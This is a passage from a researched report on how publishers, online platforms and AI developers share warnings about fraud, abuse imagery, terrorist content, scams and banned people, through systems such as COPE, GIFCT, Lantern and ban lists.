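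Wittau and colleagues' proposed database of submissions would close the gap by keeping rejected and withdrawn papers. It would probably have matched all ten suspect papers, because the researchers found them using the same kind of information that the database would hold. But it would also have matched the other 942 manuscripts that were later published elsewhere, and as far as anyone knows, nearly all of those were ordinary resubmissions. Editors would learn that another journal had rejected a paper, and might hold this against it even if its subject simply did not suit that journal.

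Such a database would also conflict with COPE's guidance. Editors are supposed to share information only when they suspect misconduct and only with colleagues who may be able to help, whereas the database would hold every author's rejections.

Much of the harm would depend on who saw the matches. The operator could keep the records private and report a match only when the text was similar and the author list had changed substantially. Editors would then not learn about authors who resubmitted under the same names. For the pharmacology journal, this rule would have produced 11 alerts instead of 952, and the researchers confirmed ten of the 11 by hand.

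Such a restricted database would miss the same kinds of cases as the researchers' own search. Its operator would need to keep records for years, since one of the ten papers resurfaced after more than four. Journals would also have to tell authors about the database in advance. The evidence comes from a single journal, but it suggests that publishers could catch some successive submissions without telling each other about every rejection.

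### Investigating papers in batches

Paper-mill papers are often easier to recognise as a group. COPE's *Systematic manipulation of the publication process* (2021) describes the warning signs, and in April 2023 COPE added a supplement on handling many suspect papers together. The supplement defines a batch as a set of articles, in one or more journals, that share signs of paper-mill activity and probably come from the same mill. The signs may include similar wording, illustrations or references, or the same pattern of manipulation.

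Editors usually investigate one paper at a time, gathering documents from its authors. In a paper-mill case, COPE suggests that they first establish what is wrong with the batch, then consider whether each paper fits the pattern. They can act before they have found every paper from the mill. They contact each group of authors separately, ask whether anyone outside the group helped with the work, and compare the wording and timing of the replies. A reasonable explanation may be less convincing if several groups send the same one.

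COPE treats requests for raw data as optional. Files from different authors can look very similar, and a journal may be unable to tell real data from invented without help from the authors' university. At the pharmacology journal, by contrast, demanding raw data worked well because most suspect authors disappeared. Such demands may therefore be more useful for discouraging submissions than for settling disputes over published papers.

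COPE's test is whether editors can still trust the content of the papers and stand behind it. They do not need direct proof that a mill produced them. This standard is lower than proof that a particular person cheated, and COPE tells journals not to suggest that an individual is to blame unless an institution's investigation supports it. A publisher that receives a warning about a batch should take it to mean that colleagues no longer trust the papers, though they may not have established what each author did.

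If the batch extends to other publishers' journals, COPE asks the investigators to try to notify those publishers through its confidential, members-only Publishers' Forum or by other private means. The forum suits batches better than individual emails do, because a publisher can describe a pattern without knowing which other publishers the paper mill has targeted. COPE has 106 publisher members, and it urges them to include smaller publishers when they share information.

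COPE wants the details kept among the editors and publishers who share them. Editors should give authors a general reason, such as concerns about peer review, without revealing the specific warning signs or the other papers in the batch. They should usually withhold details from the public and journalists too. This secrecy is meant to keep paper mills from learning what to change, but it also makes it hard for an honest author to explain why her paper resembles the others.

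United2Act, which began in 2023 with support from STM and COPE, coordinates the broader response to paper mills. Its 58 signatory organisations include publishers, research institutions and technology companies. Its first phase had five working groups, on education, corrections after publication, research into paper mills, "trust markers", and dialogue between the organisations involved. A second phase, planned to last two years, began in September 2025 and covers education, the responsibilities of each type of organisation, and outreach to funders. As STM describes it, United2Act develops common approaches and raises awareness, so a publisher with a batch of suspect papers would still need the Hub or COPE's forum to warn others.

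### Retractions as a shared record

Retraction notices can warn every publisher, including those outside these groups, if somebody collects the notices in one place. Publishers are supposed to register retractions with Crossref, the non-profit that handles permanent identifiers for articles, but many have not. According to Science Editor (2024), Crossref had just under 14,000 retractions from its members in September 2023, while the database kept by Retraction Watch, a news site about retractions, had 43,000.

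Crossref bought the Retraction Watch database that month and estimated in its announcement that the two collections together covered about 50,000 retractions. By that estimate, publishers had failed to register about 36,000 of these, and Retraction Watch had missed about 7,000. Anyone can now search both together for free. According to Crossref, each entry shows whether it came from the publisher or from Retraction Watch, and the same retraction may appear twice. The reason for a retraction is in a separate file, so software that reads only the main record cannot distinguish an honest error from fraud.

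Retraction Watch's staff enter the records by hand. They search PubMed, other indexes and publishers' websites, and readers send them tips. They also use sources such as university investigations and news reports to code the reason for a retraction, because the notice may contain very little information. Retraction Watch (2023) acknowledges that its staff can seldom search printed journals and that they rely on readers to report "stealth retractions", in which a journal removes an article without any notice. When they cannot find out when a notice appeared, they enter the date they discovered it.

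The Retraction Watch database had more than 67,000 retractions by September 2026, according to Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads*. RetractBASE's *2025 Annual report* describes a Spanish database with more than 130,000 works that publishers have retracted or withdrawn since 2000. The two projects draw on different sources and may count different things, and Retraction Watch leaves out articles that other databases have wrongly labelled as retracted, so the gap does not mean that it has missed half of all retractions. Still, a publisher that checks only one database may miss some retractions.

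Entering retractions takes time, and in April 2026 Retraction Watch told a US congressional committee that it had not finished adding those from 2025. But journals cause much longer delays. Web of Science put the Taylor & Francis journal *Bioengineered* on hold in 2024 and dropped it in May 2025, and the publisher suspended new submissions that July. In October 2026 the journal retracted another 119 papers amid an investigation into suspected paper-mill activity, according to Retraction Watch's *Bioengineered retracts 119 more papers as investigation continues* (2026). In another case, Retraction Watch reports, a journal retracted a breast cancer paper ten years after an independent investigator had pointed out problems with it.

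Publishers also differ greatly in how often they retract papers. Oppenlaender found about 4 retractions per 10,000 publications at Elsevier and 320 at Hindawi. Hindawi had a well-known paper-mill problem, but the rates also depend on how hard each publisher looks for bad papers and how willing it is to retract them. An author may therefore have no retractions only because their publisher rarely retracts papers.

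### When a journal should retract

COPE's 2025 guidelines make it easier to retract papers from paper mills. Journals should now retract a paper if they cannot verify its authorship or have serious concerns about who is accountable for the research, even without finding out who wrote it. The guidelines also list fake reviewers, the use of a paper mill and citation manipulation as ways of compromising peer review, and they classify identity theft and undisclosed AI involvement as misrepresentation.

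These grounds cover very different conduct. A named author may be the victim of identity theft, and a researcher who failed to disclose AI use may have reported real results. COPE also recommends retracting a systematic review if its conclusions depend on studies that journals have since corrected or retracted, according to Science Editor's *Committee on Publication Ethics Updates Retraction Guidelines*. The researchers who wrote such a review may have done nothing wrong. A journal that finds a retraction in an author's record therefore needs to read the reason before judging the author.

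When a journal retracts a batch of articles, each notice should say that the article belongs to a group affected by the same manipulation. If a paper's authors were not involved, COPE recommends that editors offer to have it reviewed again before the notice appears. Journals should not delay a retraction because authors are uncooperative or a university has not finished its investigation. Andrew Grey, a researcher who has exposed many unreliable papers, told Retraction Watch that he welcomed the reduced reliance on universities but found the timing "too vague". He wanted notices to appear within a few weeks of the decision. COPE's chair, Nancy Chescheir, replied that cases vary too much for a fixed deadline.

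A journal can warn readers sooner with an expression of concern, a public notice that an article may be unreliable. COPE recommends one when a credible concern will take several months to resolve, or when the evidence is serious but not conclusive. Other publishers can then check their own related papers while the investigation continues, but the notice also puts authors under public suspicion, including those the journal later clears.

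### How the arrangements compare

| Arrangement | What it reveals | Who learns it | When | Stage of proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Message between editors | Facts about one author or paper | Editors who may know something relevant | Usually after the author's reply, or lack of one | Suspicion |
| Hub's duplicate check | A similar manuscript is at another journal | The two publishers | At submission | A likely match, still to confirm |
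| Hub's watch list | Suspect email addresses and domains | Publishers using that check | At submission | Specialists' judgement |
| COPE's Publishers' Forum | Patterns in suspected paper-mill batches | COPE's publisher members | During an investigation | Suspicion based on several papers |
| Expression of concern | A published article may be unreliable | Everyone | During or after an investigation | Credible but inconclusive evidence |
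| Retraction and the Retraction Watch database | The article, its authors and usually a reason | Everyone | Often years after publication | A journal's decision, not always about misconduct |

A manuscript that a journal rejects on strong suspicion can easily escape all of these. Once the journal closes the file, the Hub stops comparing the manuscript with new ones, and there is no published article to retract. The editor may write to colleagues, but has to guess which of them will receive the paper next.

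## What online platforms and AI companies share with each other

Online platforms put their warnings in shared databases that other members can search when they find something suspicious, so a platform seldom has to guess which company to warn. The databases differ in who decides what to include and whether anyone else checks it.

### Hashes of terrorist content

The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT) runs a hash database for technology companies. A member that finds terrorist material on its service computes a hash and uploads it with a label. Other members compare what their users post with the database, and each decides under its own rules what to do about a match. According to GIFCT (2025), the hashes carry no information about the user or the platform they came from. The database can therefore help a second company find a video, but not the person who posted it.

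At first, members could add only images and videos from groups on the UN Security Council's sanctions list for al-Qaeda and Islamic State. In 2019 GIFCT began accepting footage that attackers film or stream, and it later added attackers' manifestos, branded propaganda and web addresses. GIFCT says widening the rules also helps address a bias towards Islamist extremism in counterterrorism generally.

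At the end of 2024 the database held about 2.3 million hashes of roughly 408,000 distinct items, nearly all of them images (330,000) or videos (78,000). Each item had between five and six hashes on average, presumably because members use different hash functions and the same video circulates in several versions.

Members had labelled about 91% of the hashes by type of behaviour. Of these, 76% were labelled as glorification of terrorist acts, 17% as graphic violence, 5% as recruitment or instruction, and 2% as imminent threats. Whether a clip glorifies terrorism depends heavily on context. A clip of an attack can have the same hash in a recruitment channel as in a news report, so a company that finds a match needs to look at how its own user presented the clip.

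About 13% of hashes carry another kind of label, which links the material to a particular attack. When an attacker streams a killing or posts footage of it, GIFCT can alert its members and create a label for hashes of that footage. Two attacks, a killing in Udaipur in 2022 and the Christchurch mosque shootings in 2019, account for 71% of these hashes. GIFCT activated its incident response 14 times in 2025, according to its report *Our Impact in 2025* (2026).

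A member that disagrees with an entry can add a comment in the database that other participating members can see. The company that submitted the hash may then review and remove it. By the end of 2024, only about 2% of hashes had feedback, and the vast majority of it was agreement. This could mean that the entries are good, or equally that hardly anyone checks them. Some entries may also be impossible to check, because companies delete the original material when their retention period ends. GIFCT describes removing the hash at that point as optional. People outside the member companies cannot use the feedback system, even if a hashed video is theirs.

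Seven companies joined GIFCT in 2025: Anthropic, SoundCloud, Roblox, TikTok, GitHub, Snap and 4D Hype. They brought the membership to nearly 40, according to GIFCT's *2025* (2025). Members must ban terrorist activity in their published rules, handle user appeals, publish regular transparency reports and publicly commit to human rights. To access the hashes, a member must also sign a separate agreement.

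An AI company can use the hashes to identify known propaganda people upload to its chatbot, but not new images they ask it to make. A group of GIFCT members is now discussing how to go beyond hashes by sharing web addresses, analysing audio and tracing users' movements between services (Charley G., 2026, *GIFCT’s 2025 Working Groups Deliver Multistakeholder Outputs Progressing Safety Efforts Online*).

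### Child abuse images

Members of GIFCT add hashes on their own judgement, whereas staff at the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity, look at every image before adding its hash to their list. They grade the image's severity under British law and record details that help companies elsewhere apply their own laws, and a separate team checks the grading. By the end of 2025 the list held 3,224,085 hashes, and 54 members subscribed to it, according to IWF's *All-time hash data*.

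The IWF compiles its hash list more carefully than the others, which limits how fast the list can grow. It added 317,101 images and videos in 2025, or about 870 a day. One person with an image generator could make 870 images in a few hours. Generated images are still a small part of what the charity finds, making up 4,586 of the 449,298 abuse images it recorded in 2025, or about 1%, according to IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery*. Generated images that could pass for photographs go on the same list as real ones. Cartoons and other obviously artificial images go on a separate list because British law classifies them differently.

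In the United States, the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) runs a platform that combines hashes from several organisations. One of its lists covers material that NCMEC, the IWF or the Canadian Centre for Child Protection has identified as child sexual abuse. Online services can use it for free, according to World Childhood Foundation's *NCMEC Hash Sharing Platform*. Companies also contribute hashes to NCMEC, and Google has contributed more than 2.6 million, according to its *Transparency Report*.

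Google and Meta use different video hashes, so neither could search for everything on NCMEC's list. To fix this, NCMEC and Thorn, a charity that builds child-safety software, rehashed more than 220,000 known videos in both companies' formats (Tech Coalition, *Building bridges between hash systems to combat CSAM*). Few other organisations could have done this, because it requires the original videos, which most companies may not keep.

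A platform also can't use a list if the law bars it from scanning for matches. In the European Union, a temporary exception to privacy law let platforms scan voluntarily for child abuse material until it expired on 3 April 2026. In July, the Council of the EU announced that the exception would return until April 2028 but would not cover some end-to-end encrypted messages, according to NCMEC's *Driving Advocacy with Data & Insights*.

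### Images that victims hash themselves

StopNCII.org is a service for adults whose intimate images someone has shared or threatens to share. The victim selects the image on their own phone or computer, software there computes a hash, and only the hash leaves the device. The service gives the victim a case number and sends the hash to participating platforms, which search for matches and remove those that break their rules, according to *How StopNCII.org Works*. NCMEC offers a service called Take It Down for images taken before the person was 18. The American law described below has the same name.

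Victims are understandably reluctant to send intimate pictures to strangers, and this design means they don't have to. But it also prevents StopNCII's staff from telling whether a hash belongs to an intimate picture or to, say, an unflattering photograph of a politician. A platform therefore has to check the picture itself when it finds a match. If it removed every match automatically, it would have no protection against false submissions.

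The victim also needs a copy of the picture. Engadget's *Google will upgrade its revenge porn defenses* reports that Google is joining StopNCII and notes that the service cannot help with a photograph that only somebody else has. Someone who appears in a deepfake usually has no copy until it is online. She can then save and hash it, but if its creator generates another, she has to find that one too.

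StopNCII protects two million images, according to UK Safer Internet Centre's *StopNCII.org Being Used to Protect 2,000,000 Images Online*. SWGfL, the charity that runs it, wants platforms to contribute hashes as well. A platform that received a victim's report would check the picture, hash it and send the hash to the other platforms. Victims would no longer have to know about StopNCII, and somebody would have looked at each picture before its hash was shared.

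### What the law makes platforms remove

American law requires only part of this. The TAKE IT DOWN Act gives a platform 48 hours after a valid request to remove an intimate image, real or AI-generated, and any identical copies it knows of. The Federal Trade Commission began enforcing this duty on 19 May 2026, after writing to 15 large companies the week before (FTC, 2026). Each violation can cost a platform $53,088.

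The victim does not have to report every copy on a platform, but the Act does not require the platform to tell anyone else, so if the picture is on five platforms, she has to send five requests. In its guidance, the FTC asks companies only to "consider" sharing their hashes with NCMEC or StopNCII. The Act may not even cover every copy on the first platform. It requires "reasonable efforts" to find identical copies, and Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026), a law firm's guide, gives this duty as an example of what remains uncertain. A platform could argue that a cropped or mirrored copy is not identical.

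A request must include a signature, contact details, enough information to find the image and a short statement that the person believes in good faith that it is non-consensual, but it does not have to include proof. Large fines and a two-day deadline give platforms a reason to remove images before checking the claim, so a removal under the Act is weaker evidence of abuse than an analyst's decision at the IWF. A company that receives a hash from such a removal should still look at the picture.

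Britain is closer to the system its government has said it wants, in which a victim reports an image once and every platform acts on it. The Crime and Policing Act, which became law on 29 April 2026, also sets a 48-hour limit. Ministers must designate a register of intimate images to supply information to internet companies. The government's *Crime and Policing Act overarching factsheet* says that, after an evaluation, ministers may make further regulations requiring companies to send their hashes to the register. Osborne Clarke's *Tandem laws expand UK online safety regime with new duties* (2026) says regulations could also require companies to remove anything on the register and stop users from encountering it, with penalties of up to £3 million.

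British companies therefore have no general duty yet to warn one another, but the regulator, Ofcom, already expects them to use warnings. Platforms covered by its rules were supposed to have hash matching for illegal intimate images by 30 September 2026, or to prove that another method works equally well (Ofcom, 2026). Ofcom recommends StopNCII's list and can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue. It also plans to consult by the end of the year on how its codes should reflect the 48-hour limit.

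A British victim who hashes her picture through StopNCII can now alert many platforms at once. If she reports it to a single platform instead, that platform can still choose whether to alert the others. Ofcom has also drafted guidance on how many matches people should review, which will matter more if platforms under pressure to remove images quickly begin sharing hashes.

### Lantern and signals about accounts

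Hash lists are designed to find pictures. Lantern, the Tech Coalition's programme against child sexual abuse, can also help a company find the people who share them. Its signals may include a user's name, date of birth, gender and contact details, according to the *Tech Coalition Human Rights Impact Assessment of the Lantern Program* by BSR, a consultancy that advises companies on human rights.

In one case, Meta identified a 17-year-old in Brazil who appeared to have coerced at least two girls into producing sexual images. It reported him to NCMEC and uploaded signals to Lantern, including usernames from Discord, a chat service. Discord banned the accounts it found. Roblox, a gaming platform, used the signals to find other accounts belonging to someone it had already banned for child exploitation content. Without Meta's information, Roblox might not have connected the new accounts with the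 old one.

A company may share a signal only if five conditions hold, according to the Tech Coalition:

- The law permits it.
- It complies with the legal agreement that all participants sign.
- The signal concerns a breach of the company's rules against child sexual exploitation.
- The company's public terms of service and privacy policy allow for such sharing.
- Sharing is necessary and proportionate to the suspected breach.

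Someone at the company must confirm the breach before uploading the signal to Lantern, and must attach at least one descriptive tag. Lantern does not enforce anything automatically. Each company that receives the signal must investigate for itself, and may act only if it finds that the user broke its own rules.

Companies follow stricter rules when the suspected offender is a child. They must take extra care to verify the information, and the Tech Coalition helps them send it only to the company directly concerned. These rules are especially relevant to AI tools because many people who make fake nudes of classmates are under 18.

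Before a company can join, the Tech Coalition checks that it has staff to investigate signals and a privacy policy explaining how it shares users' information. Participants must complete training and a compliance review every year. Thirty of the 31 companies did so in 2025, and the other had only joined in late December. But only 15 companies shared any signals that year, up from eight in 2024. A later count in the Tech Coalition's *Advancing child safety through signal sharing* puts participation at 35 companies, including OpenAI.

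The signals shared through Lantern in 2025 were mostly web addresses and hashes. Account information made up under 1%, so less of the exchange is about people than Lantern's case studies suggest. The Tech Coalition wants to reverse a decline in account signals, because a company is more likely to find a match if it receives several details about the same offender. Most participants (22) look up signals through a web page, which is slower than connecting their own systems to the database, as five have done.

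Companies removed 44,210 signals during the year, either because the retention period had ended or because a signal did not meet the rules. Only the company that uploaded a signal can remove it. The Tech Coalition then keeps only the signal's date and type, which is good for privacy but makes it impossible to tell later how many removals corrected a mistake.

### Banks and payment companies

People who extort children or sell abuse images need to receive money, so the Tech Coalition tested whether payment companies could use Lantern's signals. Cash App, PayPal and Western Union took part, along with Meta, Snap and the file-sharing service MEGA. The technology companies shared 1,935 signals between August 2024 and the middle of 2025, which helped to start 108 investigations, according to the Tech Coalition's *Integrating financial institutions into Lantern*. Some of the investigations led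 to reports to the US government.

In a later case, Meta shared signals about a network that appeared to be selling access to children, and Block, which owns Cash App, used them to find and close 18 connected accounts. Without Meta's information, Block would have found it hard to recognise the payments as child exploitation, because a transfer between two adults looks much the same whatever it is for.

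Payment companies can receive signals but not contribute them. This keeps customers' financial records out of the database, but a bank that discovers an offender cannot use Lantern to warn the platforms where he finds his victims. A mistake can also do more harm here, because a bank account is harder to live without than a gaming account. The Tech Coalition asked BSR to examine this extension separately because people need financial services to exercise other rights. BSR also looked at the reports of suspicious activity that banks file with governments, which American banks are not allowed to disclose to the customer.

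### What Lantern's figures say about AI

Companies shared 5,641 signals about AI-related child abuse content in 2025, up from 327 in 2024. All were web addresses from social media companies, most commonly links to nudify services. The Tech Coalition counts generative AI prompts together with keywords and does not report how many were prompts.

The Tech Coalition warns that its counts reflect what companies choose to share, so the seventeenfold increase does not show that the problem itself grew that much. Much of the increase may come from Meta, which said in June 2025 that it had given Lantern participants more than 3,800 web addresses of nudify services since March. If all of these were counted as AI-related, they made up about two thirds of the year's total.

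No AI-related signal in the 2025 count came from a company acting as an AI developer, even though developers can see things that social media companies cannot, such as the prompts a user tried before getting a forbidden image. The Tech Coalition plans to bring in more companies that offer AI services and set up a group for them. BSR, which reviewed this kind of sharing, expects AI to increase the number of abuse reports and the proportion of offenders who are minors, so developers that join will probably need the stricter rules for children more often than existing participants do.

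### Sharing information about scams

Scammers also move between companies during a single fraud. A victim may see an advertisement on one platform, talk to the scammer on another and pay through a third. In 2026, 11 companies signed the Industry Accord Against Online Scams and Fraud at a United Nations summit in Vienna. They are Google, Meta, Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI, Adobe, LinkedIn, Pinterest, Match Group, Levi Strauss and Target, according to The Next Web's *Google, Meta, Amazon and 8 other tech giants sign global accord*. The two retailers have an interest in joining because scammers impersonate well-known brands.

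The signatories agreed to share what they know about scams and to use AI to detect fake celebrity endorsements, fraudulent investments and links that imitate banks. Their main tool is the Global Signal Exchange, a database where companies submit signals, such as fraudulent web addresses and patterns of impersonation, and can retrieve those submitted by others. Google launched it in 2024 with two non-profit organisations, the Global Anti-Scam Alliance and the DNS Research Federation, although The Next Web calls it Google's.

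A scam address is a fairly easy signal to act on, because the company that receives it can often visit the page and see the fake bank. But addresses go out of date quickly, as happened when nudify services kept replacing theirs. The accord, which Apple and TikTok did not sign, is therefore likely to work only if companies share signals within hours. The Next Web notes that companies may be reluctant to reveal how much fraud occurs on their own services.

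### What AI developers tell each other

In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of the most capable AI models, announced that all its members had signed an agreement to share information. The members at the time were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The agreement covers weaknesses in models, such as ways around their restrictions; threats, such as attempts to gain unauthorised access; and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm.

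If a prompt gets one company's model to explain something dangerous, a similar prompt may work on a competitor's, and the competitor can test this as soon as it hears of the prompt. But a company that reports such a prompt also reveals a flaw in its own product to its rivals. The Forum's public description of the agreement does not include how often members share anything.

The companies' threat reports, which describe misuse they have stopped, are not much more specific. OpenAI's October 2025 report says the company bans accounts and, where appropriate, shares insights with partners. Anthropic's 2026 write-up on the resellers with thousands of fraudulent accounts says the company is sharing technical indicators with other AI developers, cloud providers and the authorities. It does not say whether these indicators would let another developer recognise the same customers.

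Meta gave a more concrete example in August 2025, when it described working with OpenAI against a scam centre in Cambodia. The scammers had used ChatGPT to write a text message containing a link to a WhatsApp chat, and then moved the people who answered to Telegram. OpenAI could see the scammers writing the message, and WhatsApp, which Meta owns, could see what happened next. This kind of cooperation relies on investigators at both companies recognising that they are working on the same case.

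No shared list of banned AI users is publicly known. Lantern comes closest, since OpenAI takes part and signals can identify accounts, but it covers only child sexual exploitation and each company has to investigate for itself. GIFCT's hashes contain no information about users. Someone whom OpenAI banned for planning violence could open an account with another developer, and none of these arrangements would be certain to warn that developer. A company can also miss a banned user's second account on its own service, as the Tumbler Ridge case showed.

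### The "content cartel" objection

The legal scholar Evelyn douek made the best-known case against such arrangements in *The Rise of Content Cartels* (2020). She uses "content cartels" to mean platforms that work together to remove content or users without adequate outside oversight. She accepts that platforms sometimes need to cooperate, particularly because small ones lack the resources to do everything themselves. But she worries that the methods companies developed for child abuse images, which are illegal almost everywhere and can usually be judged without context, have spread to material that people reasonably disagree about.

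She objects that outsiders cannot see how the companies decide. If a user's video disappears from several platforms, he may not know that they all relied on one company's judgement, or which company it was. She also objects that the largest companies' standards become everyone's. A small platform with few moderators has good reason to accept a large company's label, and users then lose the chance to find a platform with different rules.

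The companies' main reply is that each of them still decides for itself. Lantern requires a participant to find a breach of its own rules before acting. GIFCT's version of this reply is weaker, because its members may use the hashes as they like and could remove every match without reviewing it. Three quarters of the labels concern glorification, where companies that review matches are most likely to disagree, yet the database records very little disagreement. This fits douek's prediction that companies will defer to one another, although members may just rarely use the feedback feature.

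GIFCT has also become more open since 2020. It publishes its rules for inclusion and the share of hashes under each label, and in 2024 it had outside researchers lead a review of the database to improve transparency and accuracy. A human rights assessment had recommended that companies other than the four founders sit on its board, and the members elected Discord and Twitch in late 2025. The new seats make GIFCT less dependent on its founders, but they give no say to the people whose content it lists. Civil society groups and governments sit on a separate committee that can only advise.

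The Tech Coalition commissioned BSR's assessment of Lantern before the programme's launch in 2023, when ten companies were taking part. BSR considered the risks to privacy, freedom of expression and equal treatment. The Tech Coalition says the assessment informed Lantern's safeguards, which now include vetting applicants, restricting what companies may share, requiring people to review signals and limiting how long companies keep them. BSR's two later reviews, first on AI-related signals and then on payment companies, mostly recommended applying these measures consistently. They also stressed that participants must assess appeals carefully.

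These safeguards answer the objection about a single standard better than the one about secrecy. A user can appeal to the company that closed his account, but he may never learn that a signal from another company prompted the investigation. Researchers, charities, governments and police cannot join Lantern. The police are excluded for a good reason, since they could otherwise search users' details without a warrant, but that reason does not apply to an independent auditor with no power to punish anyone.

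An auditor could take a random sample of signals, ask the companies that uploaded them for the evidence, and publish the proportion that did not meet the rules. Lantern's 2025 report does not include this figure. The same audit would be harder at GIFCT because the original material for some of its hashes may no longer exist.

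## Ban lists, vouching, identity checks and submission caps

Someone who generates new material for every attempt leaves other venues few copies to match, so some venues focus on the person instead. They ban people by name, accept newcomers only if a trusted person vouches for them, check identities, or limit how much anyone can submit. These methods differ in how easily someone can evade them with a new persona and in how much they burden people who have done nothing wrong.

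### IEEE's list of banned people

IEEE, a large professional society for engineers, keeps one ban list for all its journals and conference proceedings. Its publishing rules say that each entry gives the person's name, email addresses and employer at the time IEEE discovered the misconduct, along with the activities the ban covers and how long it lasts (IEEE, 2024). The list once covered only authors but now also covers reviewers, editors and conference organisers. This change is sensible because paper mills seem to get papers into some journals through the journals' editors.

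IEEE shows the list mainly to the volunteers who handle manuscripts, and they must keep it strictly confidential. Other parts of the society can ask to consult it before they appoint leaders or give awards. IEEE Signal Processing Society's *Author education option in a plagiarism case* describes an earlier version, in which volunteers can upload a spreadsheet of authors' names and email addresses for software to compare with the list. If a name matches, they should still ask IEEE's staff to confirm the person's identity before acting. Without that step, editors would sometimes turn away an innocent person with the same name.

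The length of a ban depends on the offence. Someone who copies more than half of an article without credit can lose the right to publish with IEEE for up to five years, and a repeat offender can lose it for life. Authors can respond before the chair of IEEE's publishing board makes a final decision. IEEE removes a name from the list when the ban ends. First-time plagiarists may avoid the list by completing a course on plagiarism within 30 days. IEEE introduced the course because it was banning more people for plagiarism every year.

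Co-authors can suffer too. IEEE has a standard letter telling a group of authors that it has rejected their paper because one of them is on the list. The list is confidential, so the others could not have checked it before agreeing to work with that person.

Confidentiality also keeps other publishers from learning about bans. In 2018 IEEE found that three volunteer editors had been involved in peer-review misconduct at one of its journals. It expelled them and banned them from publishing with it but would not name them, according to Retraction Watch's *Tech society retracts 29 articles, ousts three editors for “systematic violation” of peer review policies* (2018). Another publisher could have appointed any of the three without knowing about the ban. IEEE has a letter for informing other publishers of its decisions, but only for cases in which they have published plagiarised IEEE material.

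### Bans at other venues

AIJR, a small publisher, keeps a public list, *Banned Authors*, of some of the people it has blocked for serious violations. It invites other publishers to use the list "for extra care". Any publisher can check the list for free, but employers and colleagues can also read it, and copies may survive after a ban ends.

arXiv, the main preprint server for physics, mathematics and computer science, hosts papers that have not been through peer review. In May 2026 it announced a one-year ban for authors whose papers contain "incontrovertible evidence" that they did not check what an AI model wrote. Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) gives examples, including invented references and a model's leftover offer to revise its summary. After the ban, authors would have to get each paper accepted by a reputable peer-reviewed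 journal or conference before arXiv would take it. arXiv's scientific director later told CERN Courier (2026) that this condition applies in some cases, depending on the reason for the ban, and typically ends after three papers.

arXiv usually holds all of a paper's authors responsible, but only if they agreed to be authors. It also makes an exception for scientific collaborations with thousands of members, which it trusts to identify and punish whoever posted the paper.

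Anna Abalkina, who studies paper mills, welcomed the ban because she thinks it is aimed mainly at mills. Reese Richardson, who led the study of ARDA, doubts that arXiv can enforce it. He cites an estimate that thousands of papers with invented references will appear on arXiv every year. Staff would have to judge each case and answer appeals, and if they punished only a few authors, the rest would have little reason to check their references. Authors who check their references, by hand or with software, will also avoid the ban even if the rest of the paper is worthless.

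Penalties vary a great deal between venues. Under Bratislava Law Review's *Publication Ethics and Desk Rejection Policy* (2026), the editor can ban an author for five years for an offence that would bring a one-year ban at arXiv:

| Venue | Conduct | Penalty | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEEE | Copying more than half of an article | Up to 5 years, or life for repeat offenders | Term expires; a course may replace a first ban |
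| IEEE | Concealing that another publication is considering the same article | Reminder, then a warning, then 1 year | Term expires |
| AIJR | Deliberately sending one article to several journals at once | Up to 2 years | Term expires |
| Bratislava Law Review | Invented references or undisclosed AI use | 5 years | Term expires, or the board votes unanimously to lift it |
| arXiv | Unchecked AI output | 1 year | Author asks for reinstatement and may first need peer-reviewed papers |

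These differences make it unwise to share a bare list of names. For a first duplicate submission, IEEE sends a reminder of the rules, while AIJR can impose a two-year ban. If IEEE copied AIJR's list, it would turn away people it would otherwise only have reminded. To be useful, each entry would need to include the reason for the ban and its end date, so that the second venue could apply its own rules.

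COPE does not recommend lists that prevent anyone from publishing. Its *Ethical considerations of using and maintaining watchlists* (2024) summarises a discussion among COPE members, some of whom thought a list should only prompt closer scrutiny. They wanted editors to be able to justify each decision without referring to a secret list. IEEE, by contrast, rejects a paper if any of its authors is listed. The members also discussed editors who try to protect other journals by leaving suspicious manuscripts in their submission systems, so that the authors can't submit them elsewhere. Members thought a common approach across the industry would make this less frequent.

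### A ban defeated by a shorter surname

In 2010 the Institution of Mechanical Engineers, a British professional society, banned a researcher and his co-authors from its journals after finding duplicated material in two manuscripts. Over the next ten years he published at least ten more papers in those journals under a shortened surname, according to Retraction Watch's *Author changes name, publishes 10 papers in journals that banned him*.

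He had kept the same university email address, so software that compared addresses as well as names, like IEEE's, would probably have found him at the first attempt. The case shows that a venue may fail to enforce its own ban even against someone who makes little effort to hide his identity.

Telling another venue does not guarantee that it will act, either. In 2016 a professor who had complained about the researcher's earlier work told the editor of an Elsevier journal that the researcher had changed names. The journal published the researcher's paper four months later. The editor may have judged the new paper on its merits, which would be defensible, since a different publisher had imposed the ban six years earlier.

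### Invented writers and fraudulent streams

Magazines often know little more about a new contributor than a name and an email address. Neil Clarke, who edits the science fiction magazine *Clarkesworld*, bans people who submit AI-written stories, but the bans did not keep others from trying. In February 2023 he received about 500 AI-written stories in under three weeks and temporarily closed submissions to everyone, including honest writers.

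In August 2025 the trade publication *Press Gazette* reported that *WIRED* and *Business Insider* had removed articles by "Margaux Blanchard", a freelance journalist who appears not to exist. Other outlets also removed her articles. Jacob Furedi, editor of the magazine *Dispatch*, had become suspicious when she offered him a story about a former mining town in Colorado where people secretly trained to investigate deaths. He could find no evidence that the town existed. An editor at *WIRED* became suspicious when she would not provide the details needed to pay her in the usual way.

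Both editors caught "Margaux Blanchard" by checking something other than her name. A shared ban list could have warned other outlets about that name, but whoever invented her could easily invent another journalist. A warning that described the pitches and the odd request about payment would have stayed useful for longer.

Some people upload songs through music distributors, which deliver independent musicians' recordings to streaming services, and then use bots to play the songs and earn royalties. In 2023 several distributors and streaming services, including Spotify, formed the Music Fights Fraud Alliance to share information about this fraud. A fraudster can easily invent a new artist name but has to collect the money somewhere, so bank details are better than names for recognising repeat offenders. Distributors still need to investigate before they close an account, because some musicians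 pay for promotion without realising that the new listeners are bots.

### Vouching for newcomers

A ban list blocks only the names on it, so a banned person can often get past it by using a new name. A vouching system keeps strangers out until someone trusted vouches for them.

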